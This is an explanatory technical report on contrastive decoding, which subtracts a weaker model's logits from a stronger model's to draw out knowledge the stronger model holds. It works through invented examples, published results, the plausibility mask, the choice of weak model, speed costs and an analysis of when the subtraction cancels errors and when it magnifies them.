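# Using weaker predictors as a contrast to elicit what a stronger model knows

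## Why a model may know more than it says, and how a weaker model could help

A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. It sometimes answers a question wrongly even though other evidence, such as a correct reply when the question is rephrased, indicates that it has the right answer stored. One family of methods for drawing out such answers uses a less capable predictor, which may be a small model, an earlier version of the same model or the model's own early layers. These methods compare the two predictors, here called the *strong model* and the *weak model*, and use the difference as a clue to what the strong model has learned and the weak one has not. Throughout this report, "know" and "believe" are shorthand for what a model's scores and internal activity favour.

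### Scores, probabilities and words

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The *softmax* function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A logit can be any number, and only the differences between logits affect the probabilities.

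p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i. This example uses the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a vocabulary of three tokens for simplicity, and invented numbers.

| Token | Strong model: logit | Probability | Log-probability | Weak model: logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 3.0 | 0.57 | −0.55 | 3.0 | 0.79 |
| Canberra | 2.5 | 0.35 | −1.05 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
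| Melbourne | 1.0 | 0.08 | −2.55 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

The *log-probability* is the natural logarithm of the probability. In the strong model, Sydney's logit is 0.5 higher than Canberra's, and its log-probability is also 0.5 higher, because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from each one. Papers on contrast methods therefore use the two scales interchangeably.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, so the strong model in the table answers "Sydney". Sampling in proportion to the probabilities would give "Canberra" about one time in three. When an answer is several tokens long, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it, so its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

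### Base models, fine-tuned models and families

Language models are usually trained in stages. Pretraining on general text produces a *base model*, which continues text well but does not readily follow instructions. *Fine-tuning* then trains the model further on a smaller, more targeted set of examples, such as demonstrations of good answers, or on human ratings of its replies. Most assistants the public uses are fine-tuned models.

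Developers often release a *model family*, a set of models with the same general architecture and similar training data but different numbers of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network). Google's Gemma 3 family, for instance, ranges from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. A larger and a smaller model from the same family make a natural strong and weak pair, since they differ mainly in how much they could learn from similar data.

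### Elicitation, and where the right answer was

*Elicitation* means getting a model to output knowledge or ability that it has but does not show by default. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) contrasts it with teaching: fine-tuning may bring out a latent capability or add a new one, and higher accuracy afterwards does not by itself show which happened. Whether elicitation can work depends on whether the model already had the knowledge or ability to give the right answer when it gave the wrong one.

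The correct answer may have been *ranked second*. In the table, Canberra trails Sydney by half a logit, so any correction that raises Canberra by slightly more than that relative to Sydney changes the model's answer.

The right answer may also have been *suppressed*, meaning that the model gives it almost no output probability while the network's internal activity still singles it out. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. It paired right answers with plausible wrong ones and defined knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the right answer higher. It then compared scores based only on output probabilities with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the network's hidden activations and estimates whether a proposed answer is correct. Across about 1,700 questions and three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the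 probe beat every output-based score, by 40% on average in relative terms. The gap varied widely between models, from 14% for Meta's Llama to 57% for Google's Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

One of Gekhman and colleagues' questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same name, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. "Volvo" came second with 0.012. The fuller answer, "Volvo Buses", had a probability near zero and never appeared in the 1,000 samples, but the probe ranked it first. However, they had trained the probe on other questions whose right answers they already had, a limitation that matters later.

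Finally, the answer may be *absent*. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated absent facts from inaccessible ones without looking inside the models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. Then they asked about the same fact without the passage, in different phrasings and in both directions (for example, where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). GPT-5 and Gemini 3, frontier models when the study appeared, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when answering without reasoning first. Most of large models' errors on encyclopedic facts are therefore failures of access. That is encouraging for elicitation, but developers make sure to train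 on sources like Wikipedia, and the proportions could be much worse for obscure technical matters.

No method that works on a model's output can supply an answer the model lacks. If nothing in a model's training text bore on which club hosted Oasis's debut, its logits would be the same whichever club it was. Any rule that reweights those logits would then also give the same answer, which could be right only by luck. Consistent with this, letting the reasoning-trained models work through intermediate steps recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they encoded but could not directly recall, against 5 to 20% of the facts that they did not encode. The latter successes may come from inference over other facts, or from encoded facts that the test missed. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a case in which the model had no way of knowing the answer. In a set of poem comparisons,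 the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the model was told only to pick the better poem. The paper's elicitation method, which uses no human labels, did no better than guessing.

### When the supervisor knows less than the model

When people can look up the right answer, they can spot a model's mistakes and train it not to make them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes cases where they cannot. If an assistant writes a million lines of intricate code, the person who asked for it cannot check whether the code is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. That person's ratings will contain errors, and a model trained on them may learn to reproduce those errors. In this *weak-to-strong problem*, supervisors who know less than the model need to rely on answers they cannot judge directly. Burns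 and colleagues studied the problem by training large models on labels produced by small ones.

They hoped the supervisor would only need to elicit what the model already knows, since a model that can write the code presumably also represents whether the code does what the user wanted. Human labels do not always elicit this knowledge fully. In the same work on unsupervised elicitation, the researchers chose a task on which pretrained models far outperform people, had five annotators label 48 examples, and put those labels in the model's prompt. Much of the model's ability stayed unused, and commercial fine-tuning did not bring all of it out either.

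Even perfect elicitation would only get a model to report what it believes, which Burns and colleagues call honesty. If the model has learned something false, it will report that too.

### Extra knowledge or extra error

A weak model is useful because comparing its scores with a strong model's requires no human judgment about the answer. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) chooses tokens by how far a large model's score exceeds a small one's. It does so because the faults of large models are even more common in small ones, while large models give more probability to facts that small ones never learned. An answer that the strong model scores higher than the weak one does may therefore reflect the strong model's extra knowledge. In the table, both models give Sydney a logit of 3.0, but Canberra rises from 1.0 in the weak model to 2.5 in the strong one. The strong model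 seems to have partly learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but it still gives Sydney a higher score, probably because Sydney is more famous.

Data on model families give some support to the premise that a large model encodes many facts that a smaller one lacks. Calderon and colleagues found that the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model failed to encode 85% of the facts they tested, while the 27-billion-parameter model failed to encode 23%.

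If the prompt were "Jørn Utzon designed an opera house in the city of" and every number in the table stayed the same, both models would correctly answer Sydney. The difference between the models would still favour Canberra by 1.5, but here it would reflect a mistake that the strong model makes and the weak one does not. Larger models learn new associations, and some of them are false. Li and colleagues warned in their first description of the method that small models are not always mistaken, and that penalising everything they favour would also penalise correct grammar and common sense.

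*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy averaged over 15 language tasks and 12 pairs of models, each with a weak model of 1 to 3 billion parameters and a strong one of 7 to 9 billion. After fine-tuning on correct labels, the weak models scored 79.2% and the strong ones 86.3%, and at least one of the two was right on 89.2% of questions. From these figures, only the weak model was right on about 3% of questions and only the strong model on about 10%. So when exactly one of them was right, it was the strong one a little over three times in four. Those are decent odds for treating a difference between the models as something the strong one knows, but the weak model was still right on about a fifth of the questions the strong one got wrong. The odds also apply only to final answers from well-tuned models, whereas a contrast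 method acts on every shift in the scores.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) treats the same sort of difference between models as a sign of error. One model answers a question, and the method measures how improbable that answer is under a second model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, this signal reached an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. (AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one; 0.5 is guessing.) The second model was usually larger than the first or about the same size, so a low probability from it is stronger evidence of error than one from a small model would be. Still, when one model scores an answer high and another scores it low, a contrast method rewards the answer, while this method flags it as a likely error.

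### Kinds of error, and why someone must hold the answers

*EpiCoDe* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of contrast between versions of one fine-tuned model, measures a model's error on a token as the distance between its logit and the logit that a hypothetical ideal model would give. The *shared error* is the part of the strong model's error that the weak model also makes, in the same direction. If an ideal model would give Sydney a logit of 1.0 as the capital of Australia, both models in the table are 2.0 too high, so their shared error is 2.0. The *idiosyncratic error* is the part that the weak model does not make, such as the extra 1.5 on Canberra in the opera-house question. Models that learn from the same data tend to make similar errors, so Tao and colleagues suggest that the difference between them may represent a gap in capability with the shared errors removed. *Correlated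 Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the idea that related models make similar errors, finding that when two models are both wrong, they pick the same wrong answer more often if they come from one developer or have the same base architecture.

A *confident error* is a wrong answer to which the model gives very high probability. Other models may share the error, or it may be specific to one model. In an example from Gorbett and Jana, Llama-3-8B confidently answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942 (it was 1941). The model's own uncertainty can't be used to detect such an error, because it is as low as it would be for a confident correct answer.

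The two Australian prompts have identical scores but opposite right answers, so the scores alone can't show which difference was knowledge and which was error. Somebody has to know that the capital is Canberra. Agreement between the models can't replace that knowledge. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows that, without labels, a shared error can be proved only when both models contradict themselves, for instance by accepting both that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, their verdicts look just like a correct consensus. Labels from other datasets are of limited help. A detector of shared errors that the team trained with labels scored an AUROC of 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on and about 0.64 on unfamiliar datasets.

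A fair test therefore needs *held-out ground truth*: correct answers, for the kind of question being tested, that nobody consulted while choosing the models or deciding how heavily to weight the difference between their predictions. In the real weak-to-strong problem those answers do not exist, so researchers use tasks where people do have them and withhold them from the method. Keeping the answers separate still takes discipline. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked results against the true labels many times while developing their methods, so they kept their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of their language tasks out of that development.

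## Subtracting a small model's scores from a large model's

Contrastive decoding leaves both models as they are. It runs them side by side on the same text and uses both sets of scores to choose each token. In the form set out by O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, one round goes like this:

1. Run both models on the text so far, and read off each model's logit for every token in the vocabulary.
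2. Find the strong model's most probable token, and drop every token whose strong-model probability is below a fraction α of that top probability. This rule is the *plausibility mask*.
3. For each token that remains, multiply the strong logit by 1 + β and subtract β times the weak logit.
4. Pick the token with the highest result, or turn the results into probabilities with the softmax function and sample from them.
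5. Add the chosen token to the text and start again.

The weak model never writes anything of its own, since at every step it scores the text that the pair has produced. Step 3 in symbols, with sᵢ and wᵢ for the strong and weak logits of token i, is

score(i) = (1 + β)sᵢ − βwᵢ = sᵢ + β(sᵢ − wᵢ)

The right-hand version is easier to interpret: take the strong model's score and add β times its lead over the weak model. β is the *contrast strength*, and setting it to zero gives ordinary decoding. O'Brien and Lewis used β = 0.5 and α = 0.1 for most of their experiments. (Other papers use other letters, and several write α for the contrast strength.)

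### The same rule in probabilities

Raising *e* to the power of each score turns the sum into a product:

p(i) ∝ p_strong(i) × (p_strong(i) / p_weak(i))^β

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the product for each token that passed the mask by the sum of all these products makes the results add up to one. The ratio is above 1 when the strong model gives a token a higher probability than the weak one does, and below 1 when it gives a lower one.

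The table shows two prompts at β = 0.5, where the power is a square root. The probabilities are invented, and each name counts as one token. The first prompt is "The capital of Australia is". The second is "The 1876 US patent for the telephone went to", and the right answer is Bell, although Antonio Meucci had worked on a similar device earlier and some people credit him with the invention.

| Token | Strong | Weak | Ratio | Square root of ratio | Strong × root | After contrast |
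|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| **Canberra** | 0.45 | 0.15 | 3.00 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | | | | | | |
| **Bell** | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Meucci | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Edison | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

In the Australian case, the strong model ranked the right answer, Canberra, second, and subtracting the weak model's scores moves it to first. In the telephone case, the strong model already ranked the right answer first. But it had also learned an association between Meucci and the telephone that the weak model mostly lacks, so the same subtraction moves Meucci up the ranking.

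A smaller β doesn't reliably help. One token overtakes another once β times the difference between their log-ratios exceeds the gap between their log-probabilities in the strong model. Canberra overtakes Sydney when β reaches about 0.07, and Meucci overtakes Bell at about 0.14. Setting β to 0.1 would therefore give the right answer to both prompts, but only someone who already knew the answers could have picked that value. With another pair of prompts, the wrong answer could just as easily overtake at a smaller β than the right one.

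### From products of experts to contrastive decoding

The formula above belongs to an older family of methods called *products of experts*, which multiply the probabilities that several models give to each outcome and then renormalise. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) studied how to train such combinations. A product can be sharper than the models that go into it, unlike an average, which is the more familiar way to combine models. Each model in a product can rule outcomes out. In Hinton's example for sentences, one expert checked that tenses agree and another checked that subject and verb agree in number, so a sentence that broke either rule would get a low product.

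Contrastive decoding raises the weak model's probability to a negative power, −β, in the product. Hinton didn't propose this, but he notes in a footnote to the paper that a factor needn't be a probability as long as it is positive, and 1/p_weak^β always is. The less probable a token is under the weak model, the more the product grows, whereas with a positive power a low probability would veto the token.

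Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) applied this to toxic language in *DExperts*. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on about 160,000 online comments that human raters had marked as toxic, and another copy on 1.4 million comments that no rater had marked as toxic. They called the first copy an anti-expert and the second an expert. At each token, they subtracted the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, multiplied the difference by a constant β, and added the result to the original GPT-2's logits. They also tried using the original model in place of the expert. The formula then becomes (1 + β) times the original model's logits minus β times the anti-expert's, which is the rule in step 3.

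Without steering, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 52% of prompts. Using the anti-expert alone reduced this to 19%, and using the expert and anti-expert together reduced it to 13%. But the text's quality fell more without the expert. Its perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is under a larger model) was 52, compared with 32 for the full method and 25 for plain GPT-2. Liu, Sap and colleagues attribute this to a less effective contrast. A model fine-tuned on toxic comments also learns how people write in comment sections, so subtracting its scores penalises that style as well as toxicity. The same concern applies to any weak model, because it will differ from the strong one in ways unrelated to the errors we want to remove.

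Li and colleagues replaced the specially trained anti-expert with an ordinary small model, and gave contrastive decoding its name. Their score for each token that passes the mask is simply the logarithm of the ratio:

score(i) = log p_strong(i) − log p_weak(i)

O'Brien and Lewis's rule tends to this one as β grows. To see why, divide their score by β, which doesn't change the order of the tokens:

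score(i) / β = sᵢ/β + (sᵢ − wᵢ)

As β increases, the first term shrinks towards zero and only the strong model's lead over the weak model remains. Logits and log-probabilities give the same ranking. If one samples instead of taking the top token, a large β puts almost all the probability on the token with the largest ratio of strong-model to weak-model probability.

The two forms behave differently where the models agree. If the models give identical probabilities, every log-ratio is zero, so Li and colleagues' score ties all the tokens that passed the mask, while the β form ranks them as the strong model does. O'Brien and Lewis found that weighting the models equally gave worse results than giving the weak one less weight, but they tested reasoning, whereas Li and colleagues wanted long passages without repetition. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared both forms in *Speculative Contrastive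 Decoding*. Li and colleagues' form did better on Wikipedia passages and code, while the β form did very slightly better on school mathematics.

### Why the rule needs a mask

The ratio between the two models' probabilities can be enormous even when both probabilities are tiny. Li and colleagues give the example of a passage where the right next token is "1961". The strong model gives the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of about 3 in a billion, and the weak model gives it tens of thousands of times less, so "NetMessage" scores far higher than "1961" on the log-ratio alone. Easy tokens have the opposite problem. After "unic", both models give a probability of about 0.99 to the fragment that completes "unicorn", so that fragment's log-ratio is nearly zero and worse tokens outscore it.

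The mask handles both problems by removing every token whose probability is less than a tenth of the top token's. "NetMessage" is far below that threshold, so it drops out. When the top token has probability 0.99, no other token can reach the threshold, so the token that completes "unicorn" is the only candidate left. When Li and colleagues removed the mask, their MAUVE score fell from 0.92 to 0.01. MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles human text overall, and scores near 1 are best.

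The mask matters less when β is modest, because the strong model's own score still affects the ranking. "NetMessage" could overtake "1961", which has a strong-model probability of 0.1, only if β exceeded about 1.6. This fits O'Brien and Lewis's finding that results depend little on α as long as β stays below 1.

The mask also limits which errors contrastive decoding can correct. With α = 0.1, if the strong model gives a token more than about 0.91, every other token falls below a tenth of that and is masked, so the method can't correct the error if that token is wrong. It can also miss errors made with less confidence. In the Volvo B58 bus example, Gemma gave "BMW" 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. If those were next-token probabilities, the cut-off would be 0.076 and the mask would discard the right answer before the comparison began. Setting α to 0.01 would keep "Volvo", along with any wrong answers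 in the same range.

The mask removes improbable tokens, but this alone does not seem to explain the gains from contrastive decoding. O'Brien and Lewis sampled many solutions to each mathematics problem, took the majority answer, and found that masking without subtraction brought no benefit. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) reports a similar check in which the output served as extra training text for new models of about 100 million parameters. Averaged over seven tests, text from contrastive decoding improved the new models by 4.9%, ordinary sampled text by 3.0%, and masked text without subtraction by 0.7%.

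### Choosing the weak model

Li and colleagues used the smallest model in the strong model's family as the weak model, for instance pairing a 125-million-parameter model with one of 13 billion, and found that the generated text improved as the gap in size widened. But a trigram model, which predicts each token from the two before it, made a poor contrast. A weak model is useful when it has the strong model's faults in a more obvious form, and the trigram model's mistakes are too crude to resemble the strong model's.

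A weak model's size is only a rough guide to how well it works as a contrast. In O'Brien and Lewis's experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 51.0% alone and 56.8% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the contrast. Using a fully trained 7-billion-parameter model instead lowered the score to 49.9%, but using a copy of it saved a tenth of the way through training raised the score to 57.0%. The fully trained model probably hurt because it had learned more of the correct reasoning that the strong model uses, and subtracting its scores penalises that reasoning too.

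An early copy of the strong model is therefore a natural candidate for the weak model. In the synthetic-text experiments, a checkpoint from step 500 of an 8,000-step training run gave the 4.9% improvement, compared with 3.6% for the best smaller model and 3.3% for the strong model with part of its attention mechanism randomly switched off. *Distillation Contrastive Decoding* (2024) uses this kind of random switching-off, known as dropout, so that one set of parameters can serve as both models. Dropout rates between 0.2 and 0.4 worked best in most cases. Storing the weak copy's parameters at lower precision did not reliably help. O'Brien and Lewis also weakened the strong model by putting wrong worked solutions in its prompt, which gained only one point on GSM8K.

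Changing the weak model's *temperature*, a number that divides its logits before the softmax, changes its scores without changing the model itself. A low temperature concentrates the penalty on the weak model's favourite tokens. A very high temperature spreads the penalty evenly over the vocabulary, so the result is the same as ordinary decoding from the strong model. Li and colleagues used 0.5 or 1.0, depending on the model family. O'Brien and Lewis fixed it at 1, because β and the final sampling temperature already cover almost the same range of combinations.

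The other setting is how much text the weak model sees. Li and colleagues showed it only the last token of the prompt, so that the difference would favour words the strong model predicted from the rest of the prompt, keeping the text on topic. The effect was small, with human judges finding this version more coherent in 42% of comparisons and less coherent in 40%. Hiding the prompt looks like a bad idea for question answering, because a weak model that hasn't seen the question would give a low score to every answer the question suggests, right or wrong, and the contrast would favour them all.

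### The need for a shared vocabulary

Step 3 subtracts the weak model's logit for a token from the strong model's logit for the same token, so both models must divide text into the same tokens. Models in one family usually do, and some unrelated models do too. Li and colleagues successfully paired GPT-J with GPT-2 small, which use the same tokenizer although different organisations trained them on different data. Often, though, a strong model has no suitable weaker partner. *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping* (2024) cites this as its reason for taking the weak scores from the strong model's own early layers instead.

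*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to subtract the scores of models with different tokenizers by converting both models' predictions to bytes. Computers store text as bytes, each of which has only 256 possible values. For the text so far, the method finds every valid sequence of tokens that could cover it, groups the sequences by the byte that would come next, and adds up the model's probabilities in each group. This gives a distribution over the next byte. Hayase, Liu and colleagues used the method to steer a Llama model with the difference between two OLMo models, which have a different tokenizer from Llama's. Generation is slower because the method writes one byte at a time, while an English token in their data averaged about 4.5 characters.

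The method also needs the strong model's scores, which commercial providers don't always make available. When Liu, Sap and colleagues steered GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, they could see only the 100 highest log-probabilities at each step. Reweighting just those reduced toxicity about as much as the method had in GPT-2.

### What the second model costs

A small second model adds few arithmetic operations. The number needed per token is roughly proportional to a model's parameter count, so O'Brien and Lewis estimated that a 1.5-billion-parameter model adds 2.3% to the operations of a 65-billion-parameter one, or 3.25% after allowing for slightly longer answers.

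Running the small model as well slows decoding. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, timed a Llama model with 8 billion parameters at 6.95 milliseconds per step and one with 1 billion at 3.83. The smaller model has an eighth of the parameters but took more than half as long. In whole runs, ordinary decoding was about 1.3 times as fast as contrastive decoding. Both models also have to fit in memory, and an early checkpoint used as the weaker model takes as much space as the strong one.

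*Speculative decoding* can recover some of the speed. A language model must write one token at a time, but it can check several proposed tokens in a single pass. So a cheap drafter proposes a few tokens, and the main model keeps those that are consistent with its own probabilities and replaces the first that isn't. The acceptance rule ensures that the output has the same distribution as if the main model had written every token. In Yuan and colleagues' method, the weak model does the drafting as well as providing the contrast. They derived the expected speed relative to the strong model alone:

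speedup = (1 − λ^(γ+1)) / ((1 − λ)(1 + cγ + cλ^γ))

Here γ is the number of tokens in each draft, λ is the chance that a drafted token passes the check, and c is the weak model's time per step as a fraction of the strong model's. With four-token drafts and an assumed c of 0.05, they calculated a speedup of 3.32 on GSM8K, which implies that about nine in ten drafted tokens were acceptable. But c was 0.55 in Liu, Dong and colleagues' timings of the two Llama models, and with the same acceptance rate the formula then gives a speedup of 1.15.

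A second drawback of drafting with the weak model is that it proposes the tokens that the contrast penalises. Liu, Dong and colleagues instead draft with a small network trained to imitate the strong model, which takes about 0.6 milliseconds per token. They use the weak model only for the check, where it can score the whole draft at once. With strong models of 8 billion parameters, their method ran on average 1.65 to 1.95 times as fast as plain contrastive decoding, with the same output distribution. They also trained the drafter to imitate the contrastive scores, but this gave no consistent benefit because the contrast is usually small. At 81% of positions, the strong and weak models' log-probabilities for the winning token differed by less than 1, which at β = 0.5 changes the token's weight by a factor of less than 1.65.

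Contrast still slows generation, since the same drafter was 1.3 to 1.5 times faster when paired with the strong model alone. *LightReasoner* (2025) avoids this slowdown by using the difference between the models as a training signal, after which the strong model runs without the weaker one.

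## When subtraction cancels errors and when it magnifies them

A second model is worth running only if subtracting its scores removes more error than it adds. Tao and colleagues offer a way to tell when it does. They measure errors against an ideal model's logits, so the error that remains after contrastive decoding can be worked out with simple algebra.

### What subtraction does to each part of the error

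Call the strong model's error on a token c + u, where c is the shared error and u is the idiosyncratic error. The weak model's error is mc + v. The number m compares the two models on the mistake they share, so m = 2 means the weak model makes it twice as badly. The remainder, v, is error that only the weak model makes. The weights on the two models, 1 + β and −β, add up to one, so the ideal logit comes through unchanged and the total error becomes

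(1 + β)(c + u) − β(mc + v) = (1 − β(m − 1))c + (1 + β)u − βv

Subtraction shrinks the shared error if m is above 1 and β is moderate. With m = 3, a β of 0.5 removes the error completely, while a β of 1 leaves an error as large as the original in the opposite direction. If m is 1, the shared error doesn't change. If m is below 1, the shared error is larger in the strong model than in the weak one, and subtraction increases it further.

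The strong model's idiosyncratic error u is multiplied by 1 + β whichever weak model is used, so it grows by half at β = 0.5. Liu, Dong and colleagues found the same factor when they tried a drafter with two parts, one imitating the strong model and one the weak. Combining the parts with the contrastive formula multiplied any error in the imitation of the strong model by 1 + β. The last term, −βv, adds an error that comes from the weak model alone.

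In the earlier example, the invented logits for Sydney and Canberra were 3.0 and 2.5 in the strong model, and 3.0 and 1.0 in the weak one. Suppose that, for the capital of Australia, an ideal model would give Sydney 1.0 and Canberra 5.0. Both models overrate Sydney by the same amount, so m is 1 and contrast leaves that error unchanged. The strong model underrates Canberra by 2.5 and the weak one by 4.0, so m is 1.6, and a β of 0.5 cuts the strong model's error to 1.75. This raises Canberra to 3.25, above Sydney's 3.0. Canberra also rises to 3.25 in the opera-house question, but there it rises because contrast magnifies an idiosyncratic error from 1.5 to 2.25.

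*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) documents magnified errors in models that are asked whether an object is present in a picture. The paper tracks the margin by which the model favours "Yes". Contrast adds a multiple of the difference between the strong and weak margins. For some absent objects the strong margin is larger, so contrast strengthens a hallucinated "Yes".

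### How closely the errors must match

Over many tokens, what counts is the typical size of the errors and how closely they move together. Tao and colleagues assume that the strong model's errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ε, and that the weak model's errors do the same with a standard deviation k times as large. They then work out two extremes. If the errors correlate perfectly, contrast reduces the standard deviation to (1 − β(k − 1))ε, which the paper calls a variance. If the errors are independent, contrast multiplies the variance by (1 + β)² + β²k², which is always more than 1. For any correlation ρ in between, the variance after contrast, as a multiple of the strong model's own, is

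(1 + β)² + β²k² − 2β(1 + β)kρ

With k = 3 and β = 0.5, this equals 4.5 − 4.5ρ. Perfect correlation would remove the error, and independence would make the variance 4.5 times as large. Contrast leaves the variance unchanged when ρ is about 0.78.

A smaller β lowers the correlation needed to break even. When β is close to zero, the β² terms are negligible and the multiple is roughly 1 + 2β(1 − kρ), so contrast helps only if ρ exceeds 1/k. The table gives the break-even correlation for other combinations.

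| Weak model's error (k) | β near 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 2 times | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 3 times | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 5 times | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 1.00 | impossible |

A much weaker model is therefore an advantage only at low contrast strengths. At β = 0.5, the required ρ is lowest when k is about 2.2, and it is still 0.75. Lowering β makes contrast safer but limits its benefit. If k is 3 and ρ is 0.6, the best β is 0.125, which cuts the variance by 10%, whereas a β of 0.5 would raise it by 80%.

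If c, u and v vary independently, kρ equals m times the fraction of the strong model's error variance that is shared. When half of that variance is shared, even a tiny β helps only if m is greater than 2, meaning that the weak model's shared errors are more than twice as large as the strong model's.

These figures depend on strong simplifications. The formula uses one k and one ρ for all tokens, although two models may share most of their errors on history and few on arithmetic. It leaves out the plausibility mask, and it counts an equal shift in every logit as an error even though such a shift doesn't change the probabilities.

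A smaller logit error also doesn't guarantee a right answer. Suppose an ideal model would give the right answer a logit of 2 and a rival answer a logit of 1. A strong model that gives them 4 and −1 is off by 2 on each, but it still answers correctly because its errors widen the gap. If contrast changed the two logits to 1.4 and 1.6, each would be off by only 0.6, but the model would choose the rival answer.

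### How often language models share mistakes

Since nobody has an ideal model, researchers mostly measure whether models get the same questions wrong. Gorbett and colleagues tested whether 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, would accept false claims. The correlation between two models' mistakes averaged 0.25 for the models' own outputs and 0.28 for probes of their internal activity. For the probes, it was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. The less accurate probe also made about 60% of the more accurate probe's mistakes.

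These correlations can't be compared directly with the 0.78 above, because a right-or-wrong verdict discards the size of the error, which lowers the correlation. If the underlying errors were normally distributed and each model were wrong half the time, a correlation of 0.78 between errors would become only 0.57 between verdicts. By the same conversion, the within-family figure of 0.36 suggests an underlying correlation between 0.5 and 0.6. That would be enough for a small β to help if k were 3, but too little for β = 0.5 to help with any weak model. This is a rough conversion of an average, and individual pairs vary a great deal.

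Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% on the second (13% expected by chance). *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% agreement among the models that failed a question. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 of about 12,000 questions wrong, and on one of those questions they all gave the same one of nine possible wrong answers.

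Voting doesn't remove errors like these. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Averaging models cancels their idiosyncratic errors and leaves the shared ones. Subtraction does the reverse, so it at least targets the errors that voting misses.

But subtraction works only if the weak model is more confident in the shared wrong answer than the strong model is, and agreement alone doesn't show that. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that two models agree more on their wrong answers when they are similar in size, and when both are accurate. Choosing a much smaller weak model should therefore raise k but lower ρ.

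### Which weak model worked in practice

Tao and colleagues tested this choice directly. They fine-tuned four chat models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on Chinese law questions, school mathematics and logical reasoning, using 7,000 to 18,000 training examples per task. They trained each model on the examples twice and saved a copy after the first pass. They then *extrapolated* the final model by moving its parameters a little further in the direction they had moved during the second pass, and used the result as the strong model.

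The remaining candidates for the weak model were the original chat model, the copy saved after one pass, and the final fine-tuned model. Subtracting the fine-tuned model, which was closest to the strong one, worked best for every model and task. Subtracting the one-pass copy often added nothing to the gains from extrapolation. Subtracting the original chat model often gave worse results than using the fine-tuned model alone, especially in mathematics.

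With the best choice, extrapolation and contrast together raised average accuracy by 1.0 to 3.9 points, depending on the model, and improved 117 of 120 training runs. Extrapolation alone accounted for 0.7 to 1.1 points. Contrast between the two saved copies, without extrapolation, was less dependable. In mathematics, for two of the four models, it helped in only four runs out of ten.

Earlier work on contrastive decoding favoured a wide gap between the models. The variance formula is consistent with both findings, because a closer model has a smaller k but probably a higher ρ. Tao and colleagues suggest that models of different sizes keep similar errors when all are trained on plenty of data, whereas a few updates on a small dataset can change a model's errors considerably. But they measured accuracy rather than k or ρ, so this explanation is untested.

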